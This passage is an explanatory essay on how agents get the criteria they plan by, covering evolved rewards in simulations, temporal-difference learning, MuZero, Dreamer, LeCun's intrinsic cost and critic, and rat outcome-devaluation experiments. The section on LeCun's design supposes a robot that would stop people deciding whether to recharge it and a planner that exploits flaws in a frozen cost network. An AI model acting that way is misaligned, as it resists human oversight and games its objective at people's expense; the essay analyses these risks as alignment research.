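Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built these attractions in. The psychologist Clark Hull's theory of motivation would instead treat them as learned, because exploring had led to food or comfort in the past. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had much of that experience. A learned reward also loses its force unless the animal keeps getting the primary reward it predicts, while exploration stays attractive without this. Singh and colleagues see only a difference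 of degree between a reward for play and a reward for eating or sex, since all three activities only predict reproductive success and play predicts it less directly.

### When a planner does better without fitness

Q-learners have no internal simulator, and a planner might not need this kind of help, so Singh and colleagues also tested an agent that plans. Its environment is a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor. The agent can see a worm only when the two are on the same square. It builds a model by counting what has followed each action, and at every step it works out the best plan under that model.

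| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Eating only (fitness-based) | 1.086 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.51 |
| Best reward found | 408.70 |

The planner that scored outcomes by fitness did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model left out which corridors it had recently checked, so it kept predicting food where it had eaten before and got stuck. The best reward gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989. Novelty is calculated as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action on that square, so an action last taken 2 steps ago scores 0.5 and one last taken 20 steps ago scores 0.95. Rewarding novelty kept the agent moving from corridor to corridor even though its predictions about the worm were still wrong.

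Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that the general function of rewards that depart from fitness is to compensate for an agent's limits. They write about a designer who may give an agent rewards that differ from the designer's own goals. For animals, evolution takes the designer's place.

The test of this idea varied only how many steps ahead an agent could plan. The corridors were the same as before, but the agent could now see the worm. From the least favourable position, an agent has to plan 8 steps ahead to foresee eating the worm. If it can plan only 3 steps ahead and the worm is 6 steps away, every plan scores zero, so it picks one at random.

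For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture of rewards for eating and novelty. At depth 0 the agent did not plan, so no reward could help. At depth 8 or more, rewarding only eating was optimal. At the depths in between, the novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of lookahead.

In another experiment, a mistake in the agent's model limited how well it did. A dark room in the middle of the grid had two squares that the agent could not tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward penalised being in places where the model had made wrong predictions, so the agent took the longer route around the room and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The best agent that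 avoided the room ate 0.0903.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an agent without limits would gain nothing from such rewards. They used tiny worlds, and chose novelty and model error as ingredients because they expected them to help. The experiments show that a reward that departs from fitness can make an agent fitter, but they are weaker evidence about which departures natural selection would produce.

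Evolution could also have given learners a head start without changing their criteria. Programmers do this with "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Such rewards are equivalent to setting an agent's initial estimates, which experience later overwrites. Singh and colleagues reply that such a head start would be of little use in their worlds. An inborn estimate that boxes are valuable could fade during the 10,000 foodless steps, and the agent in the corridors needs a reason to explore throughout its life.

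### Preferences for means

Economists have asked a similar question about human preferences. In 2001 Arthur Robson asked why individuals would evolve utility functions rather than fixed responses. He answered that a utility function lets an individual cope with new situations. Selection sets how much each kind of outcome matters, and the individual learns which actions lead to which outcomes.

That explains why people score outcomes, but not why they care about food and sex more than about the number of their descendants. In a passage that Singh and colleagues quote, Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels argue that a desire to maximise descendants would serve evolution best if an agent "fully understands the causal and statistical structure of the world". For an agent without that understanding, it helps to value intermediate actions such as eating.

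A rat that scored plans by how many descendants they would produce would need beliefs about which path leads to fruit and about how much a meal of fruit adds to its expected number of young. It could check the first belief in an afternoon, but it would have almost no way to check the second, and a mistake there would distort every plan that involved food. If the rat inherits a liking for fruit, its plans no longer depend on what it believes about food and reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels, like Sorg and colleagues, make an exception for an agent with no relevant limits, but no animal comes close to being one.

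Inheriting preferences for means is also risky, because the list can have gaps. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated a population whose members learned from changes in their energy. The agents lost interest in mating, and learning counteracted evolution. Adding a reward specifically for mating solved the problem. Such a gap does more harm to a good learner than to an animal that learns little, because the good learner will become efficient at everything except what its rewards omit.

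### How a good instinct can let the evaluator decay

Researchers searched for the best rewards in the corridor and box worlds, but in an earlier simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, a population did the searching. They wanted to know whether learning could occur when natural selection was the only feedback (*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, 1992). Their agents lived in an artificial world with plants to eat, predators, and trees for shelter.

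Each agent inherited two neural networks, an action network that chose what to do and an evaluation network that scored the agent's situation. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) explains that the evaluation network stayed fixed for life, while the action network could be retrained from its inherited starting point, guided by the evaluation network's scores. No one specified what was good for the agents, but those with harmful evaluation networks tended to leave fewer offspring.

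Populations that could both learn and evolve survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that could do only one. Ackley and Littman then let one well-adapted population run far beyond the original time limit, and it lasted a long time before dying out. They explain its long survival partly by the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning can steer evolution. If each generation has to learn to approach plants, agents born with a slight tendency to do so have less to learn and waste less time, so over many generations the behaviour can become inborn.

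They attribute the extinction to an effect they call shielding. Once the inherited action network produces good behaviour by itself, the evaluation network makes little difference to which agents survive. Selection then stops removing mutations that damage the evaluation network, so that network can decay.

Suppose, for illustration, that agents with a working evaluator learn to flee from predators 95% of the time, while agents with a broken one flee only by instinct. If instinct alone makes agents flee 20% of the time, a working evaluator adds 75 percentage points. If instinct makes them flee 94% of the time, the evaluator adds 1 point, and an agent with a broken evaluator is nearly as safe as one with a working evaluator.

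This arithmetic assumes that a broken evaluator teaches nothing. But an evaluator that rewarded agents for approaching predators could train away a good instinct. Selection should usually remove such an evaluator, but it might survive if agents reproduced before the training had done much harm, or if they fled so reliably that they never got close enough to a predator to be rewarded. The fault would then stay hidden until a mutation weakened the instinct or the world changed so that agents had to learn again.

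Ackley and Littman's account of the extinction comes from a case study of one population, so we cannot infer from it how common shielding is. But it shows a weakness in any argument from a criterion's ancestry. A criterion may exist because it helped an animal's ancestors survive, but selection may have stopped maintaining it many generations ago.

Learning can also protect bad instincts. In the simulation by Griffioen and colleagues, learning kept poorly adapted agents alive in conditions where evolution alone led to extinction, but it also hid their poor adaptation.

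Batali and Grundy point out that Ackley and Littman gave their evaluators an easy task. The evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy instead built abstract worlds in which nothing marked the features that affected fitness. One world has 16 states, each labeled with a four-digit binary number, and four actions, each of which flips one digit. A state with exactly two 1s raises fitness by one, a state with three or four lowers it by one, and the others have no effect.

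In some of these simulations, evolution produced evaluators that estimated the effects of actions on fitness fairly accurately. These evaluators also tended to contain systematic distortions, which often made the agents' behaviour more adaptive. Some distortions made important features of the world easier to learn. The thirst penalty is a similar distortion, because thirst does not directly reduce the agent's fitness, but an agent learns better with the penalty than without it.

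### Rewards that evolve through birth and death

In most of these experiments the researchers decided in advance what would count as fitness. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, specified only how agents are born and die. Each agent has a store of energy that rises when it eats and falls as it moves or simply stays alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to have a child, and those that are old or short of energy are more likely to die. An agent's reward at each step is:

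reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × effort of movement

A child inherits its parent's two weights with random changes. It inherits no behaviour, because every newborn starts with a random action network. Instinct therefore cannot shield the evaluator in this simulation.

The weights began near zero and could range from −10 to 10. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was almost always positive in all five runs, and usually above 4. The weight on effort was slightly negative in three runs, which would help agents save energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns, who have to move to find their first meal. For an adult that already knows how to forage, it may waste energy.

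Selection controlled these weights more closely when they affected fitness more. In a smaller arena with the same food supply, agents lived for 120,668 steps on average instead of 6,310, and the weights hardly evolved. When Kanagawa and Doya added a food with a fifth of the normal energy, its weight evolved to be negative in some cases and positive in others. When they added a poisonous food that drained energy, most runs produced agents that found it rewarding.

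The poison result is a clear example of a wrong inherited criterion. The arena could hold three normal items for every poisonous one, so an agent that ate everything in those proportions would still gain energy overall. This may be why agents with this criterion survived.

Kanagawa and Doya later added predators in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025). They start from the point that individuals cannot learn from death, so a fear of predators has to be innate. The prey inherited two further weights, one for the sight of a predator and one for the sight of other prey. They often evolved a negative weight on predators, which works like fear. This weight became stronger when the predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily. The prey did not evolve a fear of stationary pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an agent without killing it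 outright.

In two of the five standard runs, however, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong one for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that living in groups had made individual fear less necessary. In another run, the prey split into two lineages after about five million steps. One stayed in larger groups, while the other kept apart and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The second lineage became the more numerous about three million steps later.

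These results complicate the idea of an optimal reward, which Singh and colleagues defined for a fixed range of environments. In a population, other learners are part of each agent's environment. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that the best reward therefore keeps changing, with no clear fixed point for evolution to reach. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, for example, predators evolved a liking for the sight of prey in most runs, but in the two runs where most prey were attracted to predators, their reward weight for seeing prey stayed near zero. The predators may have had less need to seek out prey that came to them.

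## Learned criteria: how past reward comes to score imagined outcomes

An inherited liking for sweetness takes effect when something sweet reaches the tongue. A rat that only imagines eating fruit tastes nothing and gets no reward, yet it has to score its plan before acting on it. The score must therefore be a prediction of reward, and the rat has to learn most such predictions from meals it has eaten.

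### Passing value backwards from a reward

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, builds such predictions one step at a time. The learner keeps an estimate, V(s), of the reward that will follow each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it makes this change:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

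The learning rate, α, sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose a rat walks from a riverbank to a log, and from the log to some fruit worth a reward of 1. Both places start with a value of 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

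| After trip | Value of the log | Value of the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| Many | 1 | 0.9 |

On the first trip the bank gains no value, because it leads to a log that the rat does not yet value. By the second trip the log has value, and some of that value passes back to the bank.

Some neurons appear to signal an error of this kind. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* describes recordings from monkeys that saw a visual cue and then got a treat. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the treat no longer produced extra dopamine, but the cue did. If no treat came, the dopamine neurons fired less than usual. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised the pattern from temporal-difference learning. An expected treat gives an error of 1 − 1 = 0, and a missing one gives 0 − 1 = −1.

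The standard behind a learned value is the primary reward, because learned values cannot arise without it. If r were always 0, each update would move a value towards γ times the value of whatever came next, and since γ is less than 1, repeated updates would shrink all the values to zero.

### The score of a plan

A planner that simulates two steps can score a plan like this:

score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²V̂

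The hats mark predictions. r̂₀ and r̂₁ are the rewards the planner predicts for the first and second steps. V̂ is the learned value of the situation where the simulation stops, and it stands in for everything that would happen after that.

Suppose plan A leads to a distant orchard, while plan B passes some berries and ends at a poor patch of ground. With γ = 0.9, the scores are:

| Plan | r̂₀ | r̂₁ | V̂ | Score |
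| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.662 |

The rat chooses A. But if the orchard's true value is only 0.5, A's score should be 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.405, and B is the better plan. In that case the rat makes the wrong choice even though it predicts every step of the route correctly.

A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan tends to overrate its choice, even if its scoring errors average out to zero. Suppose it compares ten plans, each worth 0.5, and each score is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, independently of the others. There is a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that at least one score is too high, so the planner will almost always expect 0.7 and get 0.5. With only two plans, the chance would be 75%.

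The planner selects plans with high scores, and an overestimate raises a score just as well as a real benefit does. A wider search gives it more chances to find an overestimated plan. In this example the mistake does no harm because the plans are equally good, but when plans differ in quality, it can put a bad plan first.

Acting on a plan can correct the error. When the rat reaches the disappointing orchard, the temporal-difference error is negative and the orchard's value falls. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun similarly describes reinforcement learning as a way of correcting a value function that was too high or too low. Overestimates are corrected more reliably than underestimates, because a planner visits the places it overrates but may never visit a place it underrates.

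Simulating further ahead reduces the weight on V̂. At γ = 0.9, the weight is 0.81 after two steps and about 0.35 after ten. But the ten-step score also depends on ten predicted rewards, and the simulator can make an error at each step.

### MuZero and Dreamer

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes MuZero, a Google DeepMind planner that learned both the simulator and the scores. It used three learned functions. The first turned the current position into an internal state. The second predicted the next internal state and the immediate reward for any proposed move. The third estimated the value of an internal state and suggested promising moves. MuZero combined predicted rewards and a final value as in the formula above, but over many branching sequences of moves. In board games, it ran 800 simulations for each move.

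MuZero's simulator was trained only to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search would favour, so it did not have to predict what the board would look like or keep track of details that made no difference to these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules of each game built in. Its standard of success still came from the researchers, who used wins and game points as rewards. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would produce random moves forever.

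The Dreamer systems, by contrast, use imagination during training. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2025) presents DreamerV3, which learns a world model from experience and then trains on short sequences that the model generates. A critic estimates how much reward will follow each imagined state, and an actor learns to choose actions that lead to higher estimates. When the agent is playing, the actor picks each action without comparing plans.

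Dreamer 4, from Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The agent never played the real game during training, so it could not correct its overestimates by trying actions there and getting less reward than it predicted. Hafner and colleagues therefore penalised the actor, the part of the agent that chooses actions, for moving far from the behaviour in the recordings. This limits how many of the world model's errors the actor can exploit.

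### Byrnes's learned assessors

In a computer, a programmer can connect the reward signal to the critic directly. Byrnes has proposed how a brain might make the connection. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum and learns nearly everything from experience, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose wiring is mostly inherited. The steering subsystem produces primary rewards, along with reactions such as salivation and goosebumps.

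An essay about this theory in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired scientist. The bad feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem. But no inherited circuit contains the concept of a scientist, and the genes cannot specify which neurons will represent it.

Byrnes thinks the brain solves this with perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives activity from the learning subsystem and predicts one signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict salivation, while another predicts valence, the brain's overall rating of a thought as good or bad. Together they convert any thought into a standard list of predictions, which inherited circuits can respond to without access to what the thought is about.

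His main example is *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish layer cake:

1. Someone lifts a first forkful. She may sincerely believe that the cake will be delicious, but her assessors have never had a correction from this cake and predict only a mild reaction.
2. The taste signals go to her cortex and, by a separate path, to her brainstem, where inherited circuits react strongly.
3. The steering subsystem sends a correction to the assessors. They adjust their connections, so that the thought of eating this cake now leads them to predict a strong reaction.
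4. Two years later she thinks about eating the cake again. The valence assessor gives the thought a high rating, although there is no cake in the room.

A high rating for eating cake does not by itself produce a plan to get some. Byrnes (2024) argues in *The “Long-Term Predictor”, and TD Learning* that a predictor that looks only a moment ahead can predict events such as a meal in the next ten minutes if it has some extra circuitry. This arrangement is closely related to temporal-difference learning, so value can pass back from eating the cake to the thoughts that tend to come before it.

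Suppose one in five daydreams turns into a workable plan, and four in five workable plans lead to cake. If the cake is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, a workable plan is worth 0.8. A daydream is worth 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because it sometimes turns into a workable plan. In Byrnes's account, the brain keeps thoughts with high valence and replaces those with low valence, so someone who moves from daydreaming to planning tends to stay with the plan.

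One objection to this part of the theory is that the score can't depend only on how strongly an idea is active. A vivid daydream might activate the idea of eating cake much more strongly than the thought of going to a cash machine for money to buy eggs and milk, yet the trip is more likely to end in cake. Byrnes revised his account in January 2026 and now leaves open which brain signals separate a workable plan from a fantasy. He argues that such signals must exist, because people can tell the two apart, and that the assessors could learn to use them. That is reasonable, but the theory then takes for granted one of the abilities that a full account of planning would have to explain.

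He adds two complications to the simple picture of imagined outcomes. Thoughts can trigger some primary reward by themselves, which is one reason people enjoy fantasies. The steering subsystem can also either accept the valence assessor's prediction or override it. For example, someone who feels sick while ordering a cake for next week may find the phone call slightly disgusting, because inherited circuits react to the combination of her current nausea and a prediction of eating.

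The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Asterisk cites a 2023 study which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that evolution built many specialised signals there, but those regions also regulate the body and could need varied cells for that. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which suggests that a brain can have many teaching signals. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches an older tutor's song, so a reward can depend on a comparison with something the bird has learned. None of these findings identifies a Thought Assessor, and the essay acknowledges that Byrnes has not fully worked out the biology or the algorithms.

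Byrnes argues that a hunger striker's desire to eat and desire to win freedom both come ultimately from innate drives, because the striker's reasons for valuing freedom have to stop at something that simply feels good or bad. As an argument about causes, this resembles the argument from finite time. But it doesn't show which drive lies behind the love of freedom, and Byrnes admits that for many human motives nobody knows which circuits are responsible.

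### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

A similar division appears in a design for machines by LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He writes about costs instead of rewards, so a low score is good. The cost of a state s is:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC, the *intrinsic cost*, measures immediate discomfort, such as damage or a low battery. Engineers would write it in advance, and learning could not change it. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that IC could include violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. TC, the *trainable cost* or critic, predicts future intrinsic cost.

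To train the critic, the machine stores each state in a memory together with its time and intrinsic cost. It then takes an earlier state and compares the critic's prediction with the intrinsic cost that followed after some delay, δ:

error = [IC(state at time τ + δ) − TC(state at time τ)]²

Suppose a warehouse robot enters a long basement corridor with a full battery, and later the battery is nearly flat, which has an intrinsic cost of 0.8. Training moves the critic's score for the corridor towards 0.8. When the robot next imagines entering the corridor with a full battery, that state has an intrinsic cost of 0 but a total cost of about 0.8.

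To plan, an actor module proposes a series of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. Because all these parts are differentiable, the machine can calculate how a small change in any action would affect the total, and use this to improve the series. It then performs the first action and plans again. Over time it can train a faster module to imitate the plans, so that it can perform a practised skill without planning.

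LeCun's machine can score some imagined states without a learned criterion, by applying its intrinsic cost to them directly. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) presents this as a difference from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the machine contains its cost function and can evaluate a state without acting in the real world. A robot that had never been near a fire could therefore reject a plan that led into one, as long as its world model predicted the heat. An agent that learned all its scores from experience would first need to be burned, or to have some other experience it could generalise from.

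This shortcut works only if the fixed formula can read the prediction. Engineers can decide where the machine will store a battery level, which is a single number. But when they write the formula, they can't know how the world model will represent a person's distress, because the model has to learn that pattern. In Byrnes's account, brains face the same problem and have assessors because inherited circuits cannot read learned concepts.

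The critic can acquire standards that no engineer wrote. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* treats changes in the critic as the influence of culture, norms and other people. For example, a robot might learn to avoid interrupting people if interruptions had usually led to displeasure, which its intrinsic cost penalised. It would be learning a new standard through an old one, as a rat does when it learns to value an orchard.

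*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that the critic cannot evaluate predicted states without access to past experience, and that the proposed memory has no system for deciding what to keep. The objection matters more for training than for use, since a trained critic stores what it has learned in its parameters. But if the memory kept an unrepresentative selection of the past, the critic would still learn the wrong costs.

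LeCun insists that the intrinsic cost must never change, to prevent "behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". However, the intrinsic cost and the trainable critic are both weighted sums of several terms, and another module, the *configurator*, adjusts the weights to suit the task. If it could reduce the weight on pain to zero, keeping the pain term unchanged would achieve little. The configurator also needs some standard for choosing weights, and LeCun leaves open how it would get one, so the regress that the fixed cost was supposed to end starts again there.

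### Whether the fixed cost would produce the intended standards

LeCun suggests that the intrinsic cost could include social drives, such as finding it unpleasant when people are in pain. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with much of the architecture but argues that nobody knows how to write such a drive. Other terms that LeCun lists for the intrinsic cost could work against it. For instance, a robot driven to avoid a flat battery has a reason to stop people from deciding whether to recharge it.

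The proposal describes the social terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers might build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. Engineers then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze the network, and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

Two things could then go wrong, and fixing one would not fix the other. The frozen network might incorrectly score situations unlike the ones people rated. For example, it might give an excellent score to a room full of people strapped to beds who thank the robot for a constant supply of heroin. The critic might also incorrectly predict which plans will lead to a low intrinsic cost, because it has learned only from the robot's past.

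The planner makes both problems worse, for the same reason that the rat chose the overrated orchard. Suppose the robot finds that films of happy people lower its cost, and starts to edit films of its own. If some odd visual texture happens to fool the frozen network, the robot's search for lower costs will lead it towards that texture. *RL and Search Is a Terrifying Way to Build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026) compares this to images produced by maximising the output of an image classifier. The highest-scoring images were bizarre patterns unlike the photographs the classifier had learned from.

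In the same essay, Byrnes argues that in most planners of this kind, a part of the reward function that has never been active does not affect what the agent currently wants. LeCun's design would be a partial exception if its fixed cost can score imagined states. But those scores would be most reliable for simple quantities such as heat and least reliable for human welfare, where Byrnes thinks the danger lies.

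Engineers could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans, as with Dreamer 4. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but he expects the obvious versions would also stop a machine from learning new things or doing research. He also suggests that people might inspect a trained critic directly to see which plans it scores highly, if methods for interpreting neural networks became good enough. That would bypass both problems, because the aim is to know which plans the machine would rate highly.

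LeCun does not appear to have replied to this criticism directly. He later said publicly that engineers should hard-wire objectives and guardrails into AI systems as an equivalent of instincts, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*. His examples include empathy, submission to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. The simple rules are easier to write than empathy, but a machine still needs a component that recognises people, which could make mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

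The forum essay *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests changes to LeCun's proposed architecture, which includes a hierarchical world model called H-JEPA. To address the critic's errors, it recommends that agents rely on scientific models more than on intuitive guesses and keep comparing their models with one another. It calls these responses rather than solutions, and considers the problem unsolved even in humans.

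Another difficulty, raised in the discussion under Byrnes's 2023 post, is that the world model's internal representations will change if it keeps learning, so a fixed cost function that once scored them correctly may later score them wrongly. One reply was that the world model could learn slowly enough for people and the rest of the system to keep up. This would make the cost function more dependable but the machine less adaptable.

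The disagreement is still about a plan for machines that do not exist yet. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), AMI Labs, the company LeCun started after leaving Meta, had raised $1.03 billion by June 2026 to build systems that predict the results of their actions and choose among them. LeCun said human-level results would not come within the next year.

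### Planning without a separate evaluator

In all these systems, an engineer or a theorist can identify the part that scores outcomes, but some networks seem to plan without such a part. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall and make the puzzle impossible.

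The agent's design comes from earlier work by Guez and colleagues at DeepMind. It is a recurrent network, meaning it feeds its own activity back into itself, and it does this several times before each move. It has no built-in world model or search procedure. It learned from rewards for getting boxes onto targets and finishing puzzles, with a small penalty for each step.

Bush and colleagues looked for plans by training simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Both could often predict moves well before the agent made them. The predicted routes became more accurate over successive rounds of computation. When a route turned out to be blocked, the network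 often replaced it with another.

A probe might pick up information that the network contains but does not use. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the network's activity directly, using the patterns the probes had learned to recognise. In puzzles with a short route and a long one, they could make the agent take the long route by adding the pattern for it, so the internal plans helped cause the agent's moves.

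The agent has a critic, which estimated future reward during training, but it doesn't use the critic to choose moves. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025), a study of a similar Sokoban network, partly explains what criterion the agent uses instead. The study found that that network extends possible routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along it and erases its last few steps, so that another route can develop.

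The preference for boxes on targets is partly built into this procedure, because the backward routes start at targets. The network eliminates blocked routes without scoring them and comparing the scores. This resembles Campbell's vicarious selector, since an internal process removes bad routes before the agent can try them. It matches the planner's formula less closely, where sim predicts an outcome and U scores it. An observer could infer a U that matched the agent's choices, but the network might not calculate it anywhere.

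The criterion's origin is no harder to trace than before. Researchers chose the rewards, and training kept the connections that tended to produce more of them. It is still unclear whether anyone could change the agent's preferences without also changing its predictions. Researchers could investigate this by training networks on the same puzzles with different rewards, for example by making one colour of box worth more than another. If a small change inside such a network altered which box it delivered first but not its predictions about how boxes move, the network would have something like a separate evaluator after all.

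## Experiments on how animals revalue outcomes when their needs change

Researchers can change what a food is worth to a rat without changing what the rat knows about how to get it. For example, they can make the rat hungrier, or make it ill after it eats the food. If the rat's behaviour then changes straight away, its evaluator must be responding to its present condition, but if the rat first has to try the food again, its evaluator is relying on memory.

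### Making a food worthless

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an early version of this test, known as outcome devaluation, in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then paired eating the pellets with illness so that the rats developed an aversion to them. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it produced nothing, and they pressed less than rats that had no aversion.

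The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats could not learn by pressing it that the pellets had become unpleasant. A Q-learner, which keeps no record of what pressing brings, would have begun the test pressing as fast as before. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad.

Long practice weakens this ability. In 1982, Adams found that heavily trained rats could go on pressing for a food that had lost its value. The usual explanation is habit, meaning that pressing has acquired a value of its own. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest another possibility. With long training, the rat's representation of the outcome may become less specific, changing from a particular pellet to something like "tasty food", which an aversion to the pellet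 would not affect. The rat would then still be judging an outcome, but it would be relying on a vague representation and an outdated value.

### Learning what a food is worth in a new state

In a 1992 study, Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before. He then made them hungry and tested them with a lever that delivered nothing. As Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) recount in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, hunger had no detectable effect on how fast these rats pressed. Hungry rats pressed faster only if they had already eaten that food while hungry.

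The same thing happened in the opposite direction. Rats that had learned to press while hungry kept pressing when full, unless they had already eaten the pellets while full. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. An animal has to consume an outcome in a given state to learn what it is worth in that state, a process Balleine and Dickinson call *incentive learning*.

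Lopez and Paredes-Olay tested the idea with thirst. Over six days, their rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half of the rats received a flavoured sugar or starch solution on their thirsty days, and the other half received it on days with free water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for the solution while they had plenty of water. After two more days of alternation and tasting, they had a 20-minute test in which the lever delivered nothing. Each group had seven rats.

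| Tasted the solution earlier while | Tested while | Pressing in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | Clearly the highest |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | No higher than in rats that were not thirsty |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | Low |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | Low |

The second group was as thirsty as the first and knew just as well what the lever did. When Lopez and Paredes-Olay reconnected the lever, the two thirsty groups pressed at similar rates, so the animals in the second group did not find the drink less rewarding once they could taste it. Until then, their thirst had not affected how much they valued the drink.

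A further experiment ruled out the possibility that the earlier tasting had simply made some rats more excitable. Each rat learned to press one lever for sugar solution and another for starch solution, having tasted one while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When thirsty rats had to choose, they favoured the lever for the solution they had tasted while thirsty.

Thirsty rats will, however, press for very dilute sugar water without any special experience. Byrnes, in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, reports that Dickinson and Balleine think this is because it tastes like plain water. The rats have drunk water while thirsty all their lives, so they have already done the necessary learning.

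Remembered values can also mislead an animal about foods it knows well. Starlings that have eaten one food while hungry later prefer it to another, even when they are full. The value they assign to a food seems to reflect how much they needed it when they learned about it.

### A cue that became attractive before the rat had tasted anything

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, found what looks like the opposite result. They worked with 12 rats and three metal levers that slid out of the walls. One lever, accompanied by a sound, always came before a squirt of salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea. Another lever came before a squirt of sugar solution, and nothing followed the third. The rats came to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever,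 and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of a severe sodium shortage, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the salt lever without salt water. The rats approached it the first time it appeared, then sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers did not change, so the drugs had not made levers in general more attractive. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the salt lever had lost much of its attraction, although the rats had not tasted the very salty solution since the day of the test.

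All the rats' memories of that taste were unpleasant, so they could not have looked up a good one. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the lever must have led the rats to expect a salty taste, and that their brains gave this expectation a new score based on their current need. A stored value alone, such as "−2" for the salt lever, would not be enough, because it would not indicate that a lack of sodium should change it.

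A mathematical model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, illustrates the difficulty. It adjusts a cue's stored value, r, by a factor κ that represents the state of the body. In the version that fits the salt experiment, and leaving aside any later rewards, the adjusted value is:

attraction of the cue = r + log κ

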